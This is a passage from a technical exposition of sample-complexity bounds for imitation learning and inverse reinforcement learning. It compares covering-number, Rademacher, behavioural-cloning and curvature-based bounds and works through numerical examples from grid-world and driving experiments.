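or 2,983 trajectories. The number of blocks no longer appears. A grid divided into a million blocks has the same bound, so a class can have any number of features as long as the lengths of the feature vectors and the weights stay limited.

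### Every cost on a finite set of states

Abbeel and Ng remark that a learner with a separate feature for each state-action pair can represent any reward. With S states and A actions, each cost in this class is a table of SA free numbers, so the class is called tabular.

If each entry lies between 0 and 1, every table is an average of tables that contain only zeros and ones. We can draw a threshold uniformly at random between 0 and 1, then change entries above it to 1 and the rest to 0. An entry of 0.3 becomes 1 with probability 0.3, so averaging over all thresholds gives back the original table. There are 2^(SA) tables of zeros and ones, so by linearity the finite-class theorem covers the whole class with N = 2^(SA) and ln N = SA ln 2.

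Take 200 states and five actions, so SA = 1,000, with B = 10, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05. Estimating each mean to within ε/2, for both the expert and one fixed learner policy, requires

(2B²/ε²) × (SA ln 2 + ln(4/δ)) = 139,506

demonstrations and the same number of rollouts. A list of a thousand costs took 2,258 of each. The requirement now grows in proportion to the number of state-action pairs, so 100,000 pairs would take about 14 million. In the limit of continuous states, the bound is infinite, which fits with c_V, the cost that is 0 on the recorded states and 1 everywhere else.

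The bound for limited absolute weights would be much worse here. A table with 1 in half of its 1,000 entries has weights that sum to 500, which multiplies the error by 500 and the number of trajectories needed for the guarantee by 250,000, to about 530 million. The two classes have the same features, but one contains all the tables of zeros and ones, while the other requires the absolute values of the entries to sum to at most 1.

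### Covering numbers

When a class C isn't made up of averages of a short list of costs, linearity doesn't help. A more general method is to choose finitely many representatives from C so that every cost in C is close to one of them. The covering number N(κ) is the smallest number of representatives needed for every cost in C to differ from one of them by at most κ at every state and action.

Suppose c is within κ of the representative c′. Over a whole run, their discounted costs differ by at most κ/(1−γ). The same is therefore true of their expected costs and of their empirical averages, so

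|Ĵ_c(expert) − J_c(expert)| ≤ |Ĵ_c′(expert) − J_c′(expert)| + 2κ/(1−γ).

The finite-class theorem bounds the error for the representatives. If we allow ε/2 for it and ε/2 for the approximation, then κ = ε(1−γ)/4, and all the errors in C are at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ if

m ≥ (2B²/ε²) ln( 2N(ε(1−γ)/4)/δ ).

A longer effective horizon requires a finer cover, because small differences between cost functions at each step add up over the run. The finer cover usually affects the number of demonstrations only through the logarithm of its size.

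Consider a cost with d adjustable parameters, each between −1 and 1. Suppose that changing every parameter by at most t changes the cost at any state and action by at most Lt. For a cover, divide each parameter's interval into L/κ equal parts, rounded up, and keep the midpoint of each. This gives at most (L/κ)^d representatives when L/κ is a whole number, so ln N(κ) is at most d ln(L/κ). With B = 10, γ = 0.9, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, κ is 0.025, and the numbers of demonstrations are:

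| Parameters d | L = 10 | L = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12,721 | 26,537 |
| 100 | 120,568 | 258,723 |
| 1,000 | 1,199,031 | 2,580,582 |

The bound on the number of demonstrations is roughly proportional to the number of parameters. Ten times as many parameters raise it almost tenfold, while making the cost function a thousand times more sensitive to its parameters roughly doubles it.

Covering can require more demonstrations than necessary if the class has a simpler structure. For the table with 1,000 entries, estimating the expert's cost to within 1 takes 34,842 demonstrations if we use the tables of zeros and ones. A cover with κ = 0.025 has 20 possible values for each entry and takes 599,885. Reducing κ to 0.005 leaves less of the error to the approximation, but the cover still takes 284,498. The union bound counts each of this cover's 100^1,000 representatives separately, although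 most are averages of others.

### Rademacher complexity

Another way to measure a class is by how well its members can fit random noise. Toss a fair coin for each of the m recorded runs and set σ_i to +1 or −1 accordingly. Then look for the cost whose discounted totals, X_i(c), agree best with the coin tosses. The Rademacher complexity is the average result:

R_m(C) = E[ the largest value over c in C of (1/m) × (sum over runs of σ_i X_i(c)) ].

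If C contains a single cost, the complexity is 0, because the coin tosses have mean zero. A larger class is more likely to contain a cost that happens to be high on the runs with +1 and low on the others.

Let C be the class of all costs between 0 and 1 on the highway with continuous states. For any outcome of the coin flips, some cost is 1 in every state of the runs with +1 and 0 in every state of the other runs. With γ = 0.99, this cost's total is 100 on about half the runs and 0 on the rest, so R_m is 50 for every m.

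Fitting noise matters because of an argument called symmetrisation. Imagine a second set of m expert runs. J_c(expert) is the mean of the second set's average cost, so the expected value of the largest error is at most the expected value of the largest difference between the two sets' averages. Swapping a run with its counterpart in the other set changes nothing about the probabilities. We can therefore toss a coin for each pair to decide whether to swap, which multiplies each difference by σ_i. Treating the two sets separately then gives at most 2R_m. Replacing one run changes the largest error by at most B/m, so McDiarmid's inequality gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

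|Ĵ_c(expert) − J_c(expert)| ≤ 2R_m(C) + B √(ln(2/δ)/(2m)) for every c in C.

*On the Sample Complexity of Stability Constrained Imitation Learning* (2021) uses a bound of this form for a class of policies instead of costs, with a slightly larger second term. For the class of all highway costs, 2R_m alone is 100, the full range of a run's cost, so the bound is correct but uninformative.

Adding all the weighted averages of a class's members doesn't change its Rademacher complexity, because no average fits the coin flips better than the best of the original costs. Linearity therefore needs no separate argument. For N unrelated costs, the standard estimate of 2R_m is B√(2 ln N/m), about twice the error from the union bound, because symmetrisation introduces a factor of 2. For the table with 1,000 entries, R_m is at most (B/2)√(SA/m), which gives 108,774 demonstrations. That is fewer than either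 cover requires and about three times as many as the calculation with zeros and ones gives.

Rademacher complexity is hard to calculate directly for most function classes. *Learning Distributions by Generative Adversarial Networks* (2022) describes the usual approach of bounding it with covering numbers. The technique, chaining, approximates each cost through a sequence of increasingly fine covers. Costs that agree at a coarse scale share most of their error, so the union bound at each scale applies only to the small remaining difference. For a class with d parameters, this typically gives an error of order √(d/m), without the extra logarithm of m that a single cover would add.

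### Neural-network costs and dependent steps

Generative adversarial imitation learning, the method of Ho and Ermon, trains a neural network to distinguish the learner's behaviour from the expert's and uses the network's output as a reward. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *On Computation and Generalization of Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, give a guarantee for this setting. They use the average reward per step instead of discounted cost. With n expert trajectories of T steps each and rewards of absolute value at most B_r, their bound on the sampling error is of order

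B_r √( (ln N(κ) + ln(1/δ)) × ζ/(nT) ), with κ = √(ζ/(nT)).

The bound concerns the largest difference in average reward between the learned policy and the expert, over all rewards in the class. It limits how much this difference can exceed that of the best policy the learner could have chosen. Any error from stopping training early is added to the bound.

The sample size is nT/ζ, where ζ is roughly the number of steps that count as one independent step. The bound therefore depends on the number of steps instead of the number of trajectories. This is possible because Chen and colleagues assume that the present state's influence on later states decays exponentially. They cut each trajectory into short consecutive blocks and treat the odd-numbered and even-numbered blocks separately. Blocks within each group are separated by at least one whole block, so they are almost independent. They then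 replace these blocks with fully independent ones and add a small correction to the failure probability.

For example, if the dependence halves every ten steps and the constant in front of the exponential is 1, then ζ is about 143 for T = 1,000 and δ = 0.05. Five hundred trajectories, with 500,000 recorded steps in total, then count as about 3,500 independent steps.

The assumption excludes the driver who tosses a single coin before each drive, because the dependence never decays. Chen and colleagues also assume that the expert starts in its long-run distribution, so the bound does not apply to recordings that always begin on a slip road.

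A separate proof shows that gradient-based training converges when rewards are linear in fixed features. But the training converges only to a stationary point, where small changes no longer help, while the bound on sampling error requires a policy close to the best one.

### Independent pairs or independent trajectories

*Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* uses discounted rewards and measures sample size by the number m of state-action pairs, which it assumes are drawn independently from the policy's discounted visit frequencies. If the network's outputs have absolute value at most Δ, the sampling error is at most twice the Rademacher complexity on the expert's pairs, plus twice the Rademacher complexity on the learner's pairs, plus 12Δ√(ln(2/δ)/m).

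According to the paper, this explains why adversarial imitation still works with incomplete trajectories. The independence assumption makes that claim doubtful. One way to draw independent pairs is to stop each run at random and keep only its last step, so m pairs require m separate runs. Successive steps from a few incomplete recordings are not independent, and the paper makes no assumption about how quickly their dependence decays.

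Later analyses avoid the problem by counting whole trajectories. In *Provably and practically efficient adversarial imitation learning with general function approximation*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) propose a method that updates the reward by online optimisation. It chooses actions using learned estimates of future reward, with an optimism bonus that encourages exploration. For runs of H steps, it uses on the order of H² ln N/ε² expert trajectories, ignoring other logarithmic factors. This is the covering bound with H in place of B. The method also guarantees that the learner can find a good policy with a polynomial number of interactions.

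Li, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, replace the squared range with the variance of the expert's total reward. For totals between 0 and 1, the number of trajectories is of order σ² ln N/ε², where σ² is that variance and N is the size of the reward class. Fewer trajectories are therefore needed when the expert and its environment are more predictable. Their method learns a model of the transitions and assumes that the true transitions, the true reward and the optimal policy all belong to the classes it searches. The factor ln N does not appear in their lower bound, which applies to every method, so it remains partly open how many more expert trajectories a larger class requires.

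Zhou and colleagues reduce the number of trajectories needed from proportional to 1/ε² to proportional to 1/ε by changing the quantity the learner minimises. They subtract a penalty from the gap. The penalty is α/2 times the mean squared reward, summed over the steps and averaged over the expert's and the learner's behaviour. They also penalise policies that deviate from a reference policy.

The reward penalty speeds up learning by making the error fall as 1/m instead of 1/√m. For two rewards whose mean squared difference is v, the error in estimating the difference between their means is of order √(vΛ/m), where Λ is the logarithm of the covering number. The penalty offsets this error by about αv/2. The remainder is largest at v = Λ/(α²m), where it equals Λ/(2αm).

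Because the learner reuses the same demonstrations, Zhou and colleagues bound the error for every pair of rewards in a cover before considering which reward the learner picked. This squares the number of cases, which only doubles its logarithm.

The faster rate applies only to the penalised gap. With rewards between −1 and 1 over H steps, the reward penalty can be as large as αH/2, so guaranteeing a small ordinary gap requires a small α. But the remaining sampling error grows like 1/α, and choosing α to balance the two gives an error proportional to 1/√m again.

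The table compares the parts of these results that concern expert data, omitting constants and minor logarithmic factors.

| Analysis | What counts as one sample | Requirement or error |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | About ζ successive steps | Error √(ζ ln N/(nT)) |
| *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* | One independent state-action pair | Error R_m + Δ/√m |
| Xu and colleagues | One trajectory | H² ln N/ε² trajectories |
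| Li and colleagues | One trajectory | σ² ln N/ε² trajectories, for totals between 0 and 1 |
| Zhou and colleagues | One trajectory | H ln N/ε trajectories, for the penalised gap |

### The bounds at realistic network sizes

All these guarantees depend on some measure of the size of the network class, and neural-network classes are large. Chen and colleagues tested their method on three simulated control tasks, using 500 expert trajectories for each. Their reward network had two hidden layers of 1,024 and 512 units.

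For networks with D layers of width d, whose layers never lengthen a vector, their bound on the sampling error is of order

√( d²D × ln(D√(d × nT/ζ)) / (nT/ζ) ).

Suppose each trajectory had 1,000 steps and all 500,000 steps were independent, which is a very generous assumption. With d = 1,024, D = 3 and the unstated constant set to 1, the bound is about 8.4. The inputs to such a network have length at most √2, so its rewards lie between −√2 and √2, and the average rewards of any two policies can differ by at most 2.8. The bound therefore guarantees nothing. Replacing d²D with the 524,288 weights between the two hidden layers, which ignores the other layers, gives 3.4, still above 2.8.

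Reducing the full bound to 0.28, a tenth of the largest possible difference, would take about 576 million independent steps. If the dependence halves every ten steps, this would require about 82 billion recorded steps.

Chen and colleagues also tried a much smaller class. They fixed the first two layers at random values and trained only the last layer, so the reward was linear in 512 features. If the weight vector has length at most 1 and the random layers don't stretch distances, the corresponding bound is about 0.08 for 500,000 independent steps, which is small enough to be informative. The full network performed only slightly better in the tests, and its training was less stable.

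The bound for this class also contains the number of features because the proof uses a cover. The argument for weights of limited Euclidean length suggests that this factor is unnecessary when the feature vectors also have limited length.

Some bounds for full networks depend on the sizes of the weights rather than their number. *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* gives one for a network with L layers, where each layer lengthens a vector by at most a factor b_s and the Euclidean lengths of the rows in each weight matrix sum to at most b_n. The complexity of the network is then of order L^(3/2) b_s^(L−1) b_n.

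The paper divides this complexity by m, which can't be right in general, because even a class of two functions, one zero and the other nonzero, has a Rademacher complexity of order 1/√m. The covering result the paper cites includes the Euclidean norm of the whole dataset, which grows like √m. Restoring this norm changes the divisor from m to √m.

For the network with 1,024 and 512 units, b_n can be as large as 512 even if b_s is 1. With three layers, the complexity is about 2,660. Dividing this by the square root of 500,000 gives 3.8, again too large to be useful. If training kept b_n at 10, the result would be 0.07, before including constants and a logarithm. So a large network can have an informative bound if its weights stay small enough.

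Practitioners often limit the network with a gradient penalty, which discourages outputs that change steeply with the input. In the same paper's experiments, a moderate penalty worked better than none or a very strong one, while reducing the number of layers made no marked difference. The paper attributes the benefit to a smaller class of functions. This may be partly right, but limiting the slope alone does not give a useful bound in high dimensions, as the example of two identical Gaussian distributions showed. The penalty may also help by making training more stable.

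The faster rate of Zhou and colleagues doesn't solve the problem of size either. If a cover needs at least three values for each of half a million weights, the logarithm of its size is more than half a million, and the bound on the penalised gap falls below 1 only with an even larger number of expert trajectories. Their proof also requires the reward class to be convex, meaning that it contains every average of its members. The functions that a network of fixed size can represent generally don't form a convex class, because the average of two of them may need a network twice as wide.

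Fixing most of the network in advance gives much smaller bounds, but the learner has to do so without using the demonstrations. If it trains the whole network on the demonstrations and then freezes the lower layers, the 512 features depend on that data, so the bound must again account for the complexity of the full network. Layers set at random or trained on a separate set of drives avoid this problem.

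## How tight the bounds are, and when fewer demonstrations suffice

A sample-size formula gives a number of demonstrations that is enough. A learner may manage with far fewer, and in experiments it usually does.

### A grid world where a few demonstrations were enough

Abbeel and Ng measured how the number of expert trajectories affects performance on a grid of 128 by 128 squares. The agent tried to move in one of four compass directions, but 30% of the time it made a random move instead. The grid was divided into 64 blocks. Each block had a reward of zero with probability 0.9 and a random positive reward otherwise, scaled so that the 64 rewards summed to 1. Runs started from a random square, the discount factor was 0.99, and the expert followed an optimal policy. The learner knew the transition probabilities, so it could plan exactly and needed the demonstrations only to learn about the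 reward.

For comparison, Abbeel and Ng tested three learners that copy the expert's actions. The first repeats the expert's action in every square where it has seen the expert, and moves at random elsewhere. The other two apply one rule to a whole block of squares. One draws actions with the expert's frequencies in that block, and the other always takes the expert's most common action there.

Averaged over 20 random grids, inverse reinforcement learning came close to the expert's performance after only a few trajectories. It needed even fewer when the blocks with non-zero rewards were identified in advance. Copying the expert's actions square by square took far more, as expected on a grid with 16,384 squares. Using one rule per block never reached the expert's level, because such rules cannot express the optimal policy.

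The theory guarantees nothing useful with only five trajectories. At δ = 0.05, Abbeel and Ng's theorem limits the loss to 1,417, but no policy can lose more than 100 on this grid. Removing the factor k lowers the limit to 177, and it takes 16 trajectories to bring that below 100.

Part of the difference comes from how Abbeel and Ng scored the algorithm. They reported the value of the best policy in the set it produced, and identifying that policy requires the true reward. The theorem covers a mixture of policies that the learner can build without knowing the reward. The theorem must also hold for erratic experts and every allowed weighting of the blocks, whereas the experiment had optimal experts and only a few rewarding blocks.

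### Hoeffding's bound beside a Bayesian one

Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compared a Hoeffding-style bound with their own on 200 random 9-by-9 grids, with γ = 0.9. Each square had one of eight features. An optimal expert gave 100-step demonstrations, cycling through nine start squares. Abbeel and Ng's projection algorithm, a simpler version of their method, then learned a policy.

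Brown and Niekum's bound assumes that the expert is more likely to choose an action the better its long-run reward. Under this assumption, the demonstrations make some reward functions more probable than others. The method draws reward functions according to these probabilities and calculates how much the learned policy would lose under each, compared with the optimal policy. It then reports an upper confidence limit on the 95th or 99th percentile of these losses.

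The last row of the table below gives the Hoeffding bound, recalculated from Brown and Niekum's formula with their stated settings of γ = 0.9, eight features and δ = 0.05. Their printed figures fit γ = 0.95 and δ = 0.95 instead.

| Bound on the loss | 1 demonstration | 5 demonstrations | 9 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, 95th percentile | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Bayesian, 99th percentile | 1.14 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
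| Hoeffding, as printed | 142.59 | 63.77 | 47.53 |
| Hoeffding, recalculated | 101.9 | 45.6 | 34.0 |

(Their text describes the Bayesian figures as average bound errors, meaning the bound minus the true loss, but goes on to use them as bounds.)

No policy can lose more than 10 in these grids, so the Hoeffding figures are uninformative. Brown and Niekum report that this bound needs 23,146 demonstrations to reach the 0.94 that their method gives after one, but with the stated settings the number is about 11,800. By the argument for linear costs, a learner that minimises the largest difference in any feature needs only 1,314, so most of the excess comes from a loose analysis rather than from Hoeffding's inequality.

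The rest comes from the different assumptions behind the two bounds. Hoeffding's inequality uses only the total of each feature along a run. The Bayesian method also uses each action as evidence about which rewards would make that action better than the alternatives, so a single run of 100 steps can rule out many reward functions. But its guarantee depends on the model of the expert and on the prior probabilities assigned to different rewards. In the experiment both were close to the truth, and the true loss was below the 95th-percentile bound in 98% of the grids.

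When the expert instead took a random action 20% of the time, the results depended on a setting for how reliable the expert is assumed to be. With a moderate setting, the bounds remained accurate and fairly tight. With a higher setting, still within the range used in earlier work, the method treated the random actions as deliberate and often underestimated the loss. The Hoeffding bound on the gap to the expert has no such setting and also holds for a careless expert.

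A driving experiment by Brown and Niekum shows how worst-case bounds can mislead when there is little data. They gave the learner one demonstration of a car changing lanes at random without hitting anything or leaving the road, and ranked three policies by an upper bound on each policy's loss. The worst-case bound is the largest difference in any feature between the policy and the demonstration.

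| Policy | Collisions | Worst-case bound | Bayesian bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids cars, prefers the right lane | 0 | 5.51 | 0.85 |
| Ignores other cars | 13.65 | 1.93 | 1.09 |
| Tries to hit other cars | 42.75 | 4.11 | 2.44 |

The worst-case bound allows for an expert who cares only about lanes, so it ranks the safe driver last for spending more time in the right lane than the demonstrator did. The Bayesian bound uses the fact that the demonstrator kept steering around other cars, which would be unlikely if collisions didn't matter.

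### An expert who tosses a coin

Could a cleverer analysis always reduce the number of demonstrations this much? It cannot, because some experts are genuinely hard to match.

Suppose the expert turns left or right at the first step and the choice is permanent. Under cost c, every step costs 0 after a left turn and 1 after a right turn. The class contains c and 1 − c, so the learner doesn't know which direction is the good one. Let p be the expert's probability of turning right and q the learner's. The cost gap is (q − p)/(1−γ) under c and the negative of that under 1 − c. To keep both at or below ε, the learner needs

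|q − p| ≤ ε(1−γ).

Each demonstration is one toss of a coin with unknown bias p. Suppose p is either ½ + a or ½ − a, with a just above ε(1−γ). A successful learner must choose q above ½ in the first case and below ½ in the second, so its choice reveals which coin the expert has. Learning to imitate therefore takes at least as many demonstrations as telling the two coins apart.

How hard that is depends on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the coins, the average logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities when we toss the first one. Here it is

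D = 2a ln( (1+2a)/(1−2a) ),

or about 8a² when a is small. By the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, any rule for telling the coins apart after m tosses has two error probabilities that sum to at least ½ exp(−mD). If each is at most δ, then

m ≥ ln(1/(4δ))/D ≈ ln(1/(4δ)) / (8ε²(1−γ)²).

With δ = 0.05 and ε(1−γ) = 0.1, every learner needs at least 20 demonstrations, and Hoeffding's inequality shows that 185 are enough. A learner that copies the observed frequency needs about 96, by the normal approximation. If ε(1−γ) is 0.01, the lower bound rises to 2,012 and the Hoeffding upper bound to 18,445. Both grow about a hundredfold, so at a fixed absolute accuracy no method can avoid the factor 1/(ε(1−γ))² for all experts.

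The logarithmic dependence on class size can be unavoidable too. Suppose the expert sets 500 switches at the start of each run, each by an independent coin flip, and each switch has its own pair of costs like c and 1 − c. With ε(1−γ) = 0.1, the learner needs at least 97 demonstrations, compared with 20 for one switch, because it fails if it gets any of the 500 probabilities wrong.

The transitions in both examples are known and deterministic, so the only uncertainty is about the expert's choices, and more simulation would not reduce it.

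The first example is trivial if the expert is known to be deterministic, because p is then 0 or 1 and the learner can copy the turn exactly after one demonstration. The example also depends on both costs being in the class. If c were the only candidate, the learner would need no demonstrations, because turning left every time would do at least as well as any expert.

### When one visit to a state is enough

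If the expert is deterministic, one visit to a state shows what the expert always does there. A learner can copy every recorded action and do anything elsewhere. Its run then matches an expert run until it reaches a state missing from the recordings.

Let p_s be the chance that an expert run passes through state s at some point. The chance that all m recordings miss s and a new run visits it is p_s(1−p_s)^m. This is at most 1/(em), where e is about 2.718, because a state that recordings often miss is also one that new runs seldom visit. Summing over S states, the average chance of meeting an unrecorded state is at most S/(em). A run that does so can cost at most B more than the expert's, so the expected gap is at most

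BS/(em)

under every cost function with range B at once. The bound falls as 1/m instead of 1/√m, and it doesn't depend on the size of the cost class.

For 200 states and B = 10, 736 demonstrations bring the expected gap down to 1. Using Markov's inequality to guarantee a gap of at most 1 with probability 0.95 takes 20 times as many, or 14,716. With five actions, the earlier approach for arbitrary tables of costs takes about 139,000, because it estimates averages without using the fact that the expert repeats itself.

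### What known transitions save

Averages over demonstrations also reflect randomness in the environment. If a driver always brakes behind a slow car, one recording reveals the habit, but the average cost over recordings still depends on how often slow cars happened to appear. A learner with an accurate simulator can use it to compute how often slow cars appear, instead of estimating this from the expert's demonstrations.

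The learner can use this knowledge by dividing the recordings into two halves. From the first half, it learns the expert's action in many states. It runs those actions in the simulator, or calculates their effect exactly, to find the expected cost of all expert runs that stay within those states. It uses the second half only to estimate the contribution of runs that leave them.

If a fraction U of expert runs leave them, the variance of that contribution is at most UB². Bernstein's inequality then gives an error of about B√(2UL/m′), plus a smaller term, where m′ is half the number of demonstrations m and L = ln(2N/δ) for N candidate costs. Since U is at most about S/(em′), where S is the number of states, the error is of order B√(SL)/m when S is large compared with L. It falls as 1/m and grows only as the square root of S.

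The table compares bounds on the gap for 20,000 states, B = 10, N = 1,000 and δ = 0.05. The figures for copying actions bound the expected gap, and those for simulated replay use the bound on U's average as the value of U.

| Demonstrations | Copying actions | Matching average costs | Matching with simulated replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 7.4 | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| 100,000 | 0.74 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
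| 1,000,000 | 0.074 | 0.046 | 0.016 |

At 10,000 demonstrations, replay does worse than the plain average because the first half of the demonstrations misses too many states and only the second half is left for estimation. Replay does better once most runs stay in states that the first half covers.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) derives rates for runs of H steps in which the expert's policy may change from step to step. Copying the expert's actions gives a loss of order SH²/m, up to a logarithmic factor. Without the transition probabilities, no learner can guarantee a lower-order loss on every problem, even if it can query the expert in the states it reaches. When the transition probabilities are known and the expert is deterministic, the paper's algorithm reduces the loss to the order of the smaller of H√(S/m) and SH^(3/2)/m.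 Knowing the transition probabilities therefore improves the bound by at least a factor of √H.

*Minimax Optimal Online Imitation Learning via Replay Estimation* (Swamy, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2022) develops the simulation idea. Its method repeatedly runs recorded expert actions in a simulator to get a smoother estimate of which states the expert visits, and achieves the same dependence on H and m under weaker assumptions.

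### Behavioural cloning and the size of the policy class

Copying actions is the simplest form of behavioural cloning. A learner that picks its policy from a class Π can also generalise to states it hasn't seen.

Suppose Π is finite and contains the deterministic expert, and the learner picks any policy that agrees with every recorded action. Consider a policy that would disagree with the expert somewhere on more than a fraction x of the expert's runs. It agrees with all m recordings with probability at most (1−x)^m, which is at most exp(−xm). By the union bound over Π, no such policy survives, with probability at least 1 − δ, if m is at least ln(|Π|/δ)/x. The remaining policies produce the same run as the expert except with probability x, so their gap is at most xB. Setting xB = ε gives

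m ≥ (B/ε) ln(|Π|/δ).

This bound depends on the size of the policy class instead of the cost class, and the power of B/ε is 1 instead of 2.

For B = 10, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, cloning from a class of 1,000 policies takes 100 demonstrations. Matching the expert under 1,000 cost functions takes 2,120 when the learner can calculate its own expected costs. Reducing ε to 0.1 raises these requirements to 991 and about 212,000.

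The comparison reverses when the policy class is large. Abbeel and Ng's grid has 4^16,384 deterministic policies, and at ε = 10 the cloning formula gives about 227,000 demonstrations, compared with 1,570 for inverse reinforcement learning with 64 features. Cloning has to learn an action for every square, while inverse reinforcement learning learns only one reward number for every block and uses a planner to compute the actions. This explains much of the difference between the methods in Abbeel and Ng's experiment.

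The cloning formula depends on the expert being deterministic. Syed and Schapire, in *A Reduction from Apprenticeship Learning to Classification*, also allow random experts. They train a separate classifier to predict the expert's action at each of H steps, and assume that each one is wrong with probability at most x on the expert's own states. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the resulting deterministic policy earns at most

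2√x H²R

less than the expert.

The square root comes from states where the expert chooses at random. Syed and Schapire pick a threshold t and split the states into those where the expert takes the learner's predicted action with probability at least 1 − t and those where it does so less often. Always taking the predicted action in the first group adds at most tH²R to the loss. The second group accounts for at most a fraction x/t of the expert's visits, because a larger fraction would push the classifier's error rate above x. It adds at most (x/t)H²R to the loss. The total is smallest at t = √x. If the expert is deterministic, no threshold is needed and the loss is at most xH²R.

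An optimal expert is easier to imitate even if it acts at random. Suppose it tosses a coin between two actions in every state. Any deterministic copy will be wrong half the time, but both actions must be optimal, so the errors cost nothing. For an expert who falls short of the optimum by Δ, Syed and Schapire bound the learner's loss by

4xH³R + Δ.

With an optimal expert, halving the classifier's error x halves this bound, whereas halving the general bound requires cutting x to a quarter of its value. Because this bound has an extra factor of H, it is smaller than the general one only when x is below 1/(4H²), or 0.25% for ten-step runs.

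A random policy can also copy a random expert. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, study maximum likelihood, which chooses the policy that gives the recorded actions the highest probability. They measure the difference between the expert's and learner's distributions over whole runs by the squared Hellinger distance, which is never larger than the KL divergence. It falls as 1/m if the class contains the expert and isn't too rich. As Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour restate their result, a squared distance of h then limits the gap to the order of

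√(V h) + B h,

leaving out logarithmic factors. V measures how much the expert's own random choices affect a run's total reward. Randomness in the environment doesn't contribute to it.

V is zero for a deterministic expert, and the gap falls as 1/m. For the expert who tosses a coin at the start, V is B²p(1−p) and the gap falls as 1/√m, which matches the lower bound.

If no policy in the class matches the expert, more data cannot remove the remaining difference. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) analyse this case in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give a slightly sharper bound: the learner's squared distance from the expert is at most a multiple of the smallest squared distance achievable in the class, plus terms that shrink with m. The multiple grows with the logarithm of the largest ratio of the expert's probability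 for a run to the best policy's. These ratios multiply from step to step, so the logarithm can grow in proportion to the length of the run.

### Curvature and the 1/m rate

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved in 2026 that the error of inverse reinforcement learning can also fall as 1/m when the learner searches over linear rewards and the policies those rewards produce are partly random. They measured error as the KL divergence between the expert's and the learner's runs.

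Their method uses entropy regularisation. It adds β times the policy's entropy, a measure of its randomness, to the expected reward at each of T steps. The best policy for this objective is called soft-optimal. It gives every action some probability and favours those with higher long-run value:

probability of action a in state s = exp( (Q(s,a) − V(s))/β ).

Here Q is the best total obtainable after taking the action, and V is the best total obtainable from the state, both including the entropy bonus. This V is different from the variance in Foster and colleagues' bound. The smaller β is, the more the probability concentrates on the best actions.

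The learner looks for the reward under which the expert falls least short of the soft-optimal policy. If the reward has a vector of weights θ on d features, this means minimising

L̂(θ) = J*(θ) − θ · (average feature totals of the expert).

J*(θ) is the best regularised value under those weights. If the transition probabilities are known, the learner can calculate J*(θ) without demonstrations, so the demonstrations affect the objective it minimises only through the average feature totals. An error in these averages adds a linear function of θ to that objective.

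If the surface is curved like a bowl, a small tilt moves the lowest point by a distance proportional to the tilt. Near the bottom, the excess loss, which is the height above the true minimum, grows with the square of that distance. The tilt is of order 1/√m, so the excess loss is of order 1/m. This argument would fail without the entropy term, because J* would then be a maximum of linear functions, with flat pieces and sharp corners.

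Suppose the coin-tossing expert makes a single choice, with reward θ for turning right and 0 for turning left. Then J*(θ) is β ln(1 + exp(θ/β)), and L̂ is smallest when the learner's probability of turning right equals the observed frequency. If the expert turns right with probability p, the curvature is p(1−p)/β, and the feature, which is 1 for right and 0 for left, has variance p(1−p). Dividing the variance by the curvature gives β, so for large m the expected excess loss is β/(2m) and the expected KL divergence is 1/(2m), whatever p is.

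For d features, the corresponding quantity is the effective dimension d*, which is the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of the product of the covariance matrix of the expert's feature totals and the inverse of the curvature matrix. A direction contributes a lot to d* if the data are noisy and the surface is nearly flat in that direction. When the expert is soft-optimal for some reward in the class and the transitions are deterministic, d* equals βd.

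With probability at least 1 − δ, once m is large enough, the theorem bounds the learner's divergence from the expert by a constant times

(smallest divergence achievable in the class) + d* ln(1/δ)/(βm),

plus a term that falls as 1/m². In the deterministic case, the excess is therefore of order d/m. The squared error in the reward weights, measured with the curvature matrix, falls as d*/m. The theorem also covers experts outside the class, and it doesn't require the expert to visit every state.

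### How large m must be

The argument works only near the bottom of the bowl, where the curvature is roughly constant. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that within a certain distance of the best weights it changes by at most a factor of e. For the estimate to land that close, they need m to be at least a constant times

(B_A ln(1/δ)/(βλ)) × max( B_A d*/β, B_φ ).

Here λ is the smallest curvature in any direction, B_φ limits the length of a run's vector of feature totals, and B_A limits how much a policy's action choices can shift those totals. B_A can be 2B_φ if the transitions are deterministic, but the general argument requires 2TB_φ.

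With the constants in the proof and δ = 0.05, the condition requires 1,182 demonstrations from the coin-tossing expert when p = ½. It requires about 296,000 when p = 0.999, because the curvature is 250 times smaller. The condition is therefore hardest to meet when the expert is almost deterministic, although such an expert is easy to clone.

A second version of the theorem holds for every m but multiplies the error by up to 1 + 2B_A B_θ/β, where B_θ is the largest allowed length of the weight vector. Including the expert with p = 0.999 requires a B_θ of about 6.9β, which makes the factor nearly 29. Accepting this factor may be better than collecting 296,000 demonstrations.

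The rate d/m for the squared weight error can't be improved in general. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that even if the learner knows that the expert's weights lie in an arbitrarily small region, for some expert in that region this error is at least cβd/m with probability at least ½, once m is large enough. Their proof applies the principle from the two-coin example to at least 8^d possible experts.

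The upper and lower bounds depend on β, d and m in the same way, up to logarithmic factors, but their constants differ. If we state both at probability ½, the upper bound's leading term is nearly 100,000 times the lower bound, mostly because the proof of the lower bound uses a c of only about 0.00014.

They also match only when the expert is soft-optimal for a reward in the class and the transitions are deterministic. Random transitions can raise d* above βd because they add noise to the feature totals that is independent of the expert's choices. In the coin example, suppose a random transition adds 1 or −1 to the feature total with equal probability after the expert has turned. The variance at p = ½ rises from 0.25 to 1.25 while the curvature stays the same, so d* is five times as large.

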